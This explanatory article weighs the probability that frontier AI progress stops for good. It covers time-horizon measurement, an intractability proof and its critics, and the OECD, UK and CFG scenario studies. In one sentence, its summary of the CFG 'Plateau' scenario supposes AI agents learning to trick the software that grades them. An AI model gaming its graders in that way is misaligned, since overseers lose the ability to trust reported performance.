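# Could AI progress stop for good? How to judge the probability of permanent stagnation at the frontier

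## What would count as a dead end for AI?

Permanent stagnation in artificial intelligence is a hypothetical future in which the most capable AI systems stop improving and never start again. Claiming that this future is likely is much stronger than claiming that it is possible, but people often argue that it is possible and then talk as though they had shown that it is likely. Both claims also need to specify which future they mean, because "AI hits a dead end" can describe at least five quite different ones.

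Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companies first train these neural networks to predict text, then train them further to solve problems and carry out long tasks with software tools. Because the frontier is defined by whichever systems are best, it can keep advancing even if one company goes bankrupt or one line of models stops improving.

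Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers call it saturated. Scores then have little room to rise, so flat scores are no evidence that the models have stopped improving.

A second gauge is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In the standard version, the probability of success on a task of human length t is

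p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes 0.8, and it is always shorter.

That formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Models that improved at an even pace would seem to move quickly through the flat stretch and then slow down, so a bend in this chart can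 come from how horizons are measured rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much computation as last year, and new algorithms get the same result from half the computation, effective compute has grown eightfold. If it kept growing like that for years while capabilities stood still, that would be good evidence of a technical wall.

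Progress at the frontier depends on compute, data, algorithms and money. Compute is the supply of chips and of electricity to run them. Data used to mean mostly human writing, and now also includes problems with checkable answers that models practise on. Algorithms are the designs of the models and the methods for training them. Money pays for the other three, and investors and customers will keep providing it only while they expect something in return. A serious shortage of any one of these could slow progress.

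### Five futures under one name

In the mildest sense, a dead end means that one approach, such as scaling up language models, stops yielding gains while others remain open. Researchers then have to change direction, which may delay them by a few months or a few decades.

In a slowdown, frontier AI keeps improving, but more slowly than before. If the time horizon went from doubling every four months to doubling every two years, it would still grow 32-fold in a decade, though the slowdown may look like the end of progress to an investor.

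A plateau is a period of some years, possibly temporary, in which frontier AI shows little or no improvement. People often picture it as the top of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then flattens at a ceiling. This picture assumes that progress won't resume, but a flat stretch of data looks the same whether or not another rise follows.

Permanent stagnation is a plateau that never ends. No observation could confirm that, so forecasts with a date use a weaker definition, in which the plateau lasts at least until a specific distant year, such as 2100.

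The last reading is social: frontier AI might keep improving while its effect on the world stays small, perhaps because of slow diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities into products, firms and daily use. The closest thing to a standard name for a disappointing AI future is "AI-Fizzle", one of five scenarios in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak. In it, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon, and its impact is significant but disappointing by the expectations of the time. They compared this scenario with nuclear power, which excited people at first but decades later had still not fulfilled most of its potential. Many people attribute that more to social and political causes than to technical ones.

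Aaronson and Barak considered two ways AI could reach a dead end. The first is political fiat. The second is that the data and computation AI needs might grow so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain more reliable and energy-efficient for most jobs. AI would then take over or enhance some fraction of jobs and raise productivity, but the 21st century would not be the "century of AI".

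AI-Fizzle combines a claim about technology with a claim about consequences. If cost is the obstacle, laboratories could keep building better systems that few employers find worth paying for. The definition also doesn't require permanence, since Aaronson and Barak allow that humanity could move from one of their worlds to another over time. They declined to assign probabilities, though others have since done so for this scenario. The term is now also used in a different sense. On LessWrong, an online forum, it is defined as covering futures in which nobody ever creates transformative AI and AI's overall effect on civilisation stays smaller than that of the industrial or the computer revolution. Because this definition replaces "fairly soon" with "never", a probability given for one version can't be used for the other.

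Permanent stagnation includes a plateau, so it can't be more probable than a plateau. That is the only strict logical order among the five, and almost any other combination is possible. A method can stop producing gains without a plateau if another replaces it in time. Progress can plateau while the method still works if the money runs out. Society can also change a great deal after progress stops, as firms adopt existing AI.

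### How a verdict on a method became a verdict on the field

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it with help from outside contributors, and used a survey of 475 people to gauge the community's opinion. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

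*Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) includes a survey in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. Respondents could give that answer and still expect AGI by some other route, or any amount of progress that falls short of AGI.

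Only some journalists kept the finding's qualifier. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) kept it, reporting doubt that "scaling up current approaches" would reach human-level intelligence. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* kept the goal in its headline, but the article narrowed "current approaches" to language models and reported that most of the researchers believed tech companies had arrived at a dead end. Further down, it added that progress in AI was not dead and pointed to reasoning models, which spend more computation on each question. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* dropped the goal from its headline, which describes the industry as pouring billions "Into a Dead End".

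The definition of AGI varied across the coverage. Live Science took it to mean systems that learn as effectively as humans or better, while Landymore wrote of AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* noted that the field has no formal definition. It also reported that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place. This seems inconsistent with the gloomier headlines, because opposing a pause isn't an obvious position for someone who thinks the research is at a dead end, though people can oppose one for many reasons.

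Respondents could also choose which topics to answer, so not all 475 researchers answered every question. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on AI with a physical body, and 36% (about 171 people) those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Live Science reported that 79% of the survey's respondents thought perceptions of AI didn't match reality. That figure appears to come from this chapter's questions, and if so, it represents about 135 people, or 28% of the sample. The 76% on AGI is probably also based on fewer than 475 answers.

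In early 2025 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organise the report, said the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. Some respondents cited flat benchmark scores and the fact that OpenAI had not released GPT-5. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by the start of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve.

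This doesn't refute the 76%, who may yet be right about the method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward signal strengthens what works. Whether that counts as "scaling up current approaches" is a matter of judgment. But anyone who took the respondents to be predicting an end to progress in the field was wrong within a year.

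### Three people who all say 10%

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. An investor, an engineer and a historian might each report a credence of 10% that "AI will stagnate".

The investor means a slowdown, in which the frontier will be advancing at less than half its present rate by 2030. The engineer means that the best AI system will stop improving before 2040 and stay at that level for at least three years, for any reason, including a government ban. The historian means that progress will stop before 2040 for reasons other than a ban and will still not have resumed by 2100.

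The engineer thinks nine out of ten such plateaus would end before 2100, so their answer to the historian's question must be 10% of 10%, or 1%, and slightly less once bans are excluded. The historian's answer is 10%, so the two differ by a factor of ten or more, although they seemed to agree. The historian can't hold that 10% and also share the engineer's view of how plateaus end, unless they think a plateau is practically certain. We can't infer the investor's view about 2100 from their 10%. Averaging the three numbers would produce another 10% that doesn't answer any of the three questions.

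### What a usable question has to fix

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that expert surveys on AGI give substantially different results depending on how the question is framed. A question about stagnation needs to specify at least five things.

A question about whether AI progress has stopped must first specify a measure. "Time horizon" alone is not specific enough, so the question must also name the kind of task and the success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with what OpenAI and Google observed when their own staff used AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

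It also needs a measure that will still work decades from now. Cotra put the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times. For a question that runs to 2100, a head-to-head comparison looks safer. Evaluators would keep a copy of the old system, give it and the newest one the same fresh tasks, and see which does better.

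A definition of a dead end also needs a threshold for how much improvement still counts as none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurement error could therefore determine whether progress appears to fall below a threshold of, say, 20% improvement. A threshold of "less than one doubling in five years" would be much harder to trigger by accident.

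The start date matters because a stop in 2090 would follow six more decades of progress, which is hardly what people fear or hope for when they talk of a dead end. Some forecasters will prefer to define the start by a level of capability and ask about stagnation before AGI. The duration has to be specified too, as a number of years or an end date, to distinguish permanent stagnation from a plateau.

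Finally, forecasters must decide whether a deliberate halt counts as a dead end. Capabilities would stop improving whether the cause was a treaty against large training runs or a technical barrier. Halts should be excluded from a forecast about the limits of the technology but included in one about what AI will be like in 2100.

A usable version of the question might read: "Will there be a date before 2040 after which, through the end of 2100, no AI system wins more than 60% of head-to-head comparisons on new professional tasks against the best system of that date? Stagnation caused by a deliberate halt counts." The wording is clumsy, but two people who both answer 10% would be assigning that probability to the same outcome.

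A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters choose and call the reference class. A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Lindy's law is the rule that a process of unknown nature should last about as long again as it already has.

### The frontier in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published its latest measurements of public models' abilities relevant to AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite contains tasks that are more open-ended and much longer than those in the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal puts the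 current doubling time for the length of tasks models can finish at roughly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year. By Cotra's account, that length doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

The models are weaker at tasks where nobody can check success automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal task horizon, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The horizon still grew, and the dispute is over how fast the frontier is moving.

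AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. In a heavily redacted study released earlier in November, METR claimed, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If the recent doubling time holds, the one-week horizon will reach two weeks by about March 2027.

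## Is permanent stagnation possible at all?

Almost everyone would agree that permanent stagnation is possible, but they may mean different things by "possible", which has at least four senses. An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if no law of nature forbids it. A good outcome is practically possible if people could achieve it with the time, money and skill they will have, and a bad one is practically possible if they could fail to avoid it with those resources. An outcome is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out.

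Whatever is practically possible is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible. Epistemic possibility falls outside that order because it depends on what people know. In 1999, for example, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every algorithm for a certain logic puzzle must be. For 27 years nobody could tell whether it was true, so its truth was epistemically possible. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, called it "toast". Its truth had never been logically possible, because a mathematical statement that can be disproved can't be true without contradiction.

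Permanent stagnation is clearly possible both logically and physically, since no law of nature prevents everyone from stopping AI development tomorrow and never resuming it. The disagreement is about what is possible in practice and what we know, and the two sides often use "possible" in different senses. People who say that AI "could hit a wall" usually mean that nobody has shown it won't, which is an epistemic claim. People who answer that human-level machines must be possible because human brains exist are making a physical claim. Both claims can be true, so the two sides conflict only when one calls human-level AI inevitable and the other calls it infeasible, which are both claims about practice.

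### What the brain proves

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, has a page called *But won’t we run out of data*. It points out that a human being runs on about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb. The brain uses roughly a fifth of that. People also learn from far less data than today's AI systems do.

The brain is a physical object that has general intelligence and runs on a few tens of watts, so the laws of nature allow such an object to exist. The same laws apply to objects that grow and objects that people build, so they also allow a machine with human-level intelligence.

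People who believe that thinking requires a non-physical soul will reject the premise that the brain's physical workings are enough. But one can accept the whole argument and still believe that no digital computer can do what neurons do, because the conclusion covers any kind of machine, including ones nobody knows how to build yet. The claim about data is weaker than the one about energy, because evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and some of that history might have to count as "training data".

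With those reservations, the argument shows that if AI stalls for good below the human level, the cause won't be a law of nature. But an existence proof doesn't show how to build something or how long that will take. Anyone who watched a bird in the year 1000 could see that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, but couldn't have known that people would need another nine centuries to build an aeroplane.

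*But won't we run out of data* draws a stronger conclusion, that a shortage of data would slow AI laboratories only until they invented more efficient methods. The brain shows only that such methods can exist, so the page relies on other evidence that someone will invent them, such as humanity's record with problems it knows to be solvable. It also cites two trends. Leading AI hardware has been getting 40% more energy-efficient each year, and from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Together those rates would cut the energy needed for a given result about fourfold per year. The brain's efficiency shows that nothing in physics requires the trends to end before they reach that level, but not that they will continue that far. The page answers the question in its title with "Probably not", and it concedes that AI techniques might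 still hit some sort of wall.

The brain also doesn't prove anything about abilities that humans lack. If a machine has already done something no person has managed, the evidence that it is possible comes from the machine. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of the informal proofs in a research paper. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits not having imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

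### A proof that learning a human-like mind is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human cognition may be a form of computation, and that machines could reproduce it in principle. They think this is worth very little, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "flying pigs are also possible in principle". Their own claim is about practice. They say they have proved that no feasible procedure can learn human-like cognition from data.

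The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many error-free examples as time allows from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that humans might show in them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to exist. The only restriction on the resulting program is that it must fit into a memory of size K.

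Ingenia's target is also very low. Let n be the length of the description of a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let B_s be the human-like ones in that situation. The learned algorithm A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and A must beat 1% by the margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia can fail on some attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

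Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Otherwise they call it intractable. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to an artificial puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a size limit k. The solver is promised that either some efficient program within the size limit predicts every label correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the puzzle belongs to a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

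Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. A solver could feed it the labelled strings as though they were situations and human behaviours, with K set to k. The solver would run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh strings and keep the best one. That program would beat a coin toss if a perfect program existed, but not if none did. Checking its score would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that puzzle is intractable, no fast learning method can exist.

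van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity of it. They call existing systems "decoys", and argue that performance cannot scale up to situations of real-world complexity.

Since the paper appeared in 2024, frontier AI has gone from completing software tasks that take minutes to completing tasks that take about a work week. A defender of the theorem could reply that longer tasks don't make a system human-like, but that reply makes the theorem much less useful for predicting stagnation. In the theorem, a machine succeeds by choosing a behaviour that humans might show, so it fails if it gives a better answer than any human would give. Even if the proof is sound, frontier AI could keep improving indefinitely without ever passing Ingenia's test.

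### The trouble with the distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A learning method might therefore work well on human behaviour but fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver could not use such a method, so the contradiction would not arise.

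Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess, and photographs have structure too. To prove that learning from human data is intractable, someone would have to define the distribution of that data mathematically and show that it is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy compares assuming intractability without this proof to declaring a particular logic puzzle hopeless because puzzles of its type can be hard, even though some have a structure that makes them easy.

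The same reasoning would also rule out things that machines can already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify them. Machines have done so since 2012. A defender might answer that ImageNet is a narrow task of limited size, and van Rooij and colleagues do allow that simple cases may be solvable. That answer is harder to apply to Guerzhoy's other example. By the same argument, a machine couldn't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a fixed level, which is easy however large the picture is.

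Hirahara mentions a detail that also counts against the broad reading. In the theorem's hard cases, a standard method for solving linear equations easily finds a rule that fits the samples, but it is hard to decide whether a small program could do the same work. So the difficulty seems to come from the limit on memory, and an engineer with room for a somewhat longer program could avoid it. AI developers have limited memory too, but they don't need a model close to the shortest possible.

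One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must contain some unlearnable parts, such as the output of a secret code. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the intermediate steps or the algorithm's code, which would make learning easier. If someone removes these on purpose, the problem becomes hard but uninteresting. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a random key they have never seen, so failing to do so tells us little about whether a machine can learn to reason.

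Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable, and grants that we may never find inductive biases good enough for AGI. Inductive biases are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others, and learning methods work because they have them. For instance, networks designed for images learn easily from photographs because their design suits the structure of photographs. Failing to find good enough biases would be one way for progress to stagnate permanently, and no theorem shows that this will or won't happen.

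### Which conjecture the proof needs

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removed the support for many results about which problems are hard, but the proof by van Rooij and colleagues is not one of them. Hirahara showed that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most researchers believe that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, but nobody has proved it.

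Strictly, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than that, because Hirahara's argument uses randomness. It must assume that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm even if the algorithm is allowed to make random choices and occasional mistakes. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is also unproved. Van Rooij and colleagues say that they "formally prove" infeasibility, but they have at most proved it on that condition.

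The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a much stronger claim. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to roughly n · log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. The number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm doesn't settle P versus NP.

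The refutation does weaken the case for treating "NP-hard" as "exponentially slow". Growth faster than every fixed power of n can be mild at realistic sizes. The function n^(log log n) eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but with base-2 logarithms its exponent is only a little over 4 when n is a million.

We may also need to be slightly less confident that P differs from NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a list, from about two years earlier, of reasons to believe that it does. One was that many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems or to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The list's author was more convinced by the fact that a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would make everything in NP easy, but noted that this is not a proof.

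Theorems of this kind describe what happens as n grows without limit, and may have no bearing on the sizes people deal with. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the better of the new algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The refutation is a landmark in theory but makes no practical difference. Hardness results can be just as remote from practice. According to Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical cases of NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.

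### A ceiling exists, but how high is it?

There is a much simpler argument that AI progress must end somewhere. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* (Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt, 2024) starts from the fact that every cognitive system, natural or artificial, has limited resources for computation. Suppose that all the matter and energy people can ever use would let them store and run programs of at most m bits. There are only finitely many such programs. If each took the same test with the same time and energy, at least one would get the highest score. No later system could beat that score under the same conditions, so progress on that test has a ceiling.

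This argument works for any m, so it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. In noughts and crosses the ceiling is so low that a child can reach it, because two careful players always draw. In chess it is at least as high as today's best programs, which are far better than any human player, and nobody knows how much better perfect play would be. We have no reason to think the ceiling for general intelligence is as low as the one in noughts and crosses. The physical ceiling for machines also can't be lower than what brains already do.

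The practical ceiling on AI could be lower than the physical limit if people never found better systems or could never afford them. If that ceiling were near the present level, AI would remain a useful tool that still needed people for much of its work. If it were far above human ability, progress would stop only after machines had become better than people at nearly everything.

A forecast that AI progress will stop, without specifying the level it reaches first, would count stops at both low and very high ceilings. Progress could reach even a very high ceiling this century. If effective compute quadrupled every year, it would reach a limit a trillion times today's level in about 20 years. A question about whether any AI will improve on the best system of 2040 could therefore resolve as "stagnation" even if superhuman machines had already transformed the world. Asking about stagnation before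 AGI would exclude that case.

None of these arguments rules out permanent stagnation, at a low or high level of capability. The brain shows that better machines can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them. The supposed proof that human-like AI is infeasible doesn't establish this, but its failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will succeed. A forecaster who accepts all this should give permanent stagnation a probability above zero, but that could still be one in a million or nine in ten. Showing that stagnation is likely, and not just possible, takes a different kind of evidence.

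## How does a possibility become a probability?

In January 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of today's neural networks, said there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" in AI. In the same interview he called stalling "an unlikely scenario" and expected progress to continue (Milmo 2026, *'We could hit a wall'*). These remarks are consistent. "Unlikely" means a probability below one half, and "a clear possibility" means one well above zero, so Bengio could have meant 5% or 35%.

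Bengio also made no claim that the wall would be permanent. He described a plateau caused by an unforeseen difficulty that researchers don't solve "quickly", which could include one that took them ten years. He gave no date or level of capability. These omissions hardly mattered in an article about financial risk, because even a 5% chance of a wall justified a warning when analysts at Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres by 2028.

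In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, argued for taking both ends of the range seriously. He wrote that he would not be surprised if language models beat human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if, after five years, they were cheaper and better only in "normal" ways. He thought neither extreme was likely.

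Suppose one reader gives each extreme 5% and the middle 90%, while another gives each extreme 30% and the middle 40%. Both agree with Carlini, although the second thinks the extremes are six times as probable as the first does.

In the slow future Carlini describes, progress mostly slows down, though the essay also calls a five-year plateau possible. Training data, computing power or funding might run out, or the design of language models might have a hard limit. Carlini's example of the funding risk is the American space programme. Its share of the federal budget rose fortyfold in seven years, then halved within five more and never recovered, and when Carlini wrote, nobody had walked on the Moon for more than fifty years.

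Carlini also asked sceptics to write down, in advance, something language models would never do. Of the essay's candidates, producing new knowledge seemed as if it may have been the last barrier, though it was hard to define. Nineteen months later, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A sceptic who had chosen producing new knowledge would now have to choose something else or give up the claim that there is something models will never do.

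### Four futures from the OECD

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does policy research, published a more systematic treatment, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature up to October 2025 and interviewed nine technical experts, including Bengio and Stuart Russell. They built four scenarios, which a larger OECD expert group reviewed, and made each one concrete by extrapolating METR's time horizons to mid-2030 at a 50% success rate.

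| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stays flat | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the 2025 rate | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month |

In the stall scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although companies keep finding uses for them. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, was one piece of evidence for this scenario. It cost 15 times as much per word of output as the older GPT-4o, but users who compared their answers didn't prefer it. Hobbs and colleagues also thought that training models to reason might help only in fields like mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. AI developers might run short of computing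 power, data or new ideas, as they had run short of ideas in earlier "AI winters". AI tools might also fail to make people more productive. In one randomised trial, experienced developers worked about 20% more slowly with them.

Much of this evidence was already in dispute. GPT-4.5 and its successor, GPT-5, scored substantially higher than older models on a range of benchmarks. GPT-5 could complete coding tasks that take a person 26 minutes with an 80% success rate, compared with 2 minutes for GPT-4o. Other trials found that AI tools made developers faster.

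Hobbs and colleagues offered two arguments against a stall. First, researchers had improved algorithms steadily since 2012 and would probably find more improvements by 2030. Second, larger models would probably bring some progress even if the returns were disappointing. The second argument is harder to answer because a stall requires gains close to zero. Most of the evidence for a stall consists of gains that were smaller than people had hoped, which fits a slowdown at least as well.

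The nine experts expected performance in 2030 to match the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some included a stall, but they had little confidence in their own predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of the four scenarios. "Plausible" therefore means little more than "not ruled out by the evidence", and it applies only up to 2030. Even a precise probability for the OECD's stall would apply only to a plateau lasting a few years.

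### Other scenarios, with and without a plateau

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published four months later, doesn't include a stall. In its two slowest scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028. The causes in "Slow Burn" are limited computing power, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier", geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, which still means systems "substantially more capable" than those of 2026.

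The method helps explain why. For the first edition, in 2023, officials chose five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and rewritten stories, but keeps many of the same themes. The vote didn't measure how probable each combination was. The range of outcomes also depends on which extremes officials chose, and they set the low extreme for capability above the present level.

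*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios with two endings each, and one of them is a plateau scenario. In "Plateau", which starts in mid-2025, companies use up the good data on the internet and fail to replace it with synthetic data. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In 2027 a leading company gambles on a training run with five times as much computation as any public model has used. In one ending the run succeeds and progress resumes, so the plateau ends within a year or two. In the other the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash and people speak of a new AI winter, but the story stops in 2029, far too early to call the plateau permanent.

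### Why the scenarios come without numbers

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the future too uncertain. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, arguing that collecting data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Its five scenarios are for testing policies. A department can check whether its plan for retraining workers, for example, would work in each scenario without knowing which one will happen.

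There are also technical obstacles to giving these scenarios probabilities. The probabilities of a set of outcomes must add up to 1 only if exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Neither the OECD's scenarios nor the British ones cover every future, and the British ones can also blend into each other. The scenarios are also very detailed. "Slow Burn" includes a market correction in 2028, populist campaigns against AI and a narrower American lead over China. If a scenario has ten such details, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. A forecaster would learn more from a probability for one variable, such as the level of capability in 2030.

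Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the need for them, though. Suppose a ministry can spend £10 million on a contingency plan that would save £200 million if AI stalled. The plan is worth buying if the chance of a stall is above 5%, so the ministry's decision will depend on whether it thinks the chance is that high, even if nobody writes down a probability. Planners could instead look for policies that do tolerably well in every scenario, but then their choice depends heavily on which scenarios they include. A British department using the five official ones would never test its plans against a stall.

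### What 2026 has already overtaken

The OECD's marker for a stall was out of date before it was published. Hobbs and colleagues put the time horizon at about two hours in late 2025 and allowed for one doubling, to four hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours by mid-January 2026.

Frontier AI is now also close to the marker for "slows". The OECD seems to count 24-hour days, because a two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches between 500 and 600 hours by mid-2030, and 24 such days are 576 hours. If so, "2 days" means 48 hours of human work. In November 2026, Faisal reported a horizon of about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, so frontier AI has nearly reached the 2030 level of the slowdown scenario three and a half years early. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 576 hours, the marker for "continues", in early 2028. These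 comparisons are rough because METR has changed its tasks since Hobbs and colleagues made their extrapolations.

CFG's "Plateau" has been less accurate about timing. It predicted that by late 2026, a data wall and a general "investment drought" would be keeping companies from training larger models. But according to Newsroom America, Anthropic had recently held a blockbuster stock-market listing, and METR found rapid improvement in capabilities. "Plateau" was more accurate about where models would improve. It predicted that they would excel at tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, and that training on those tasks would not carry over well to other work. METR's results on tasks that need judgment fit that prediction.

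The British scenarios have hardly been tested, because their slowdown starts after 2028.

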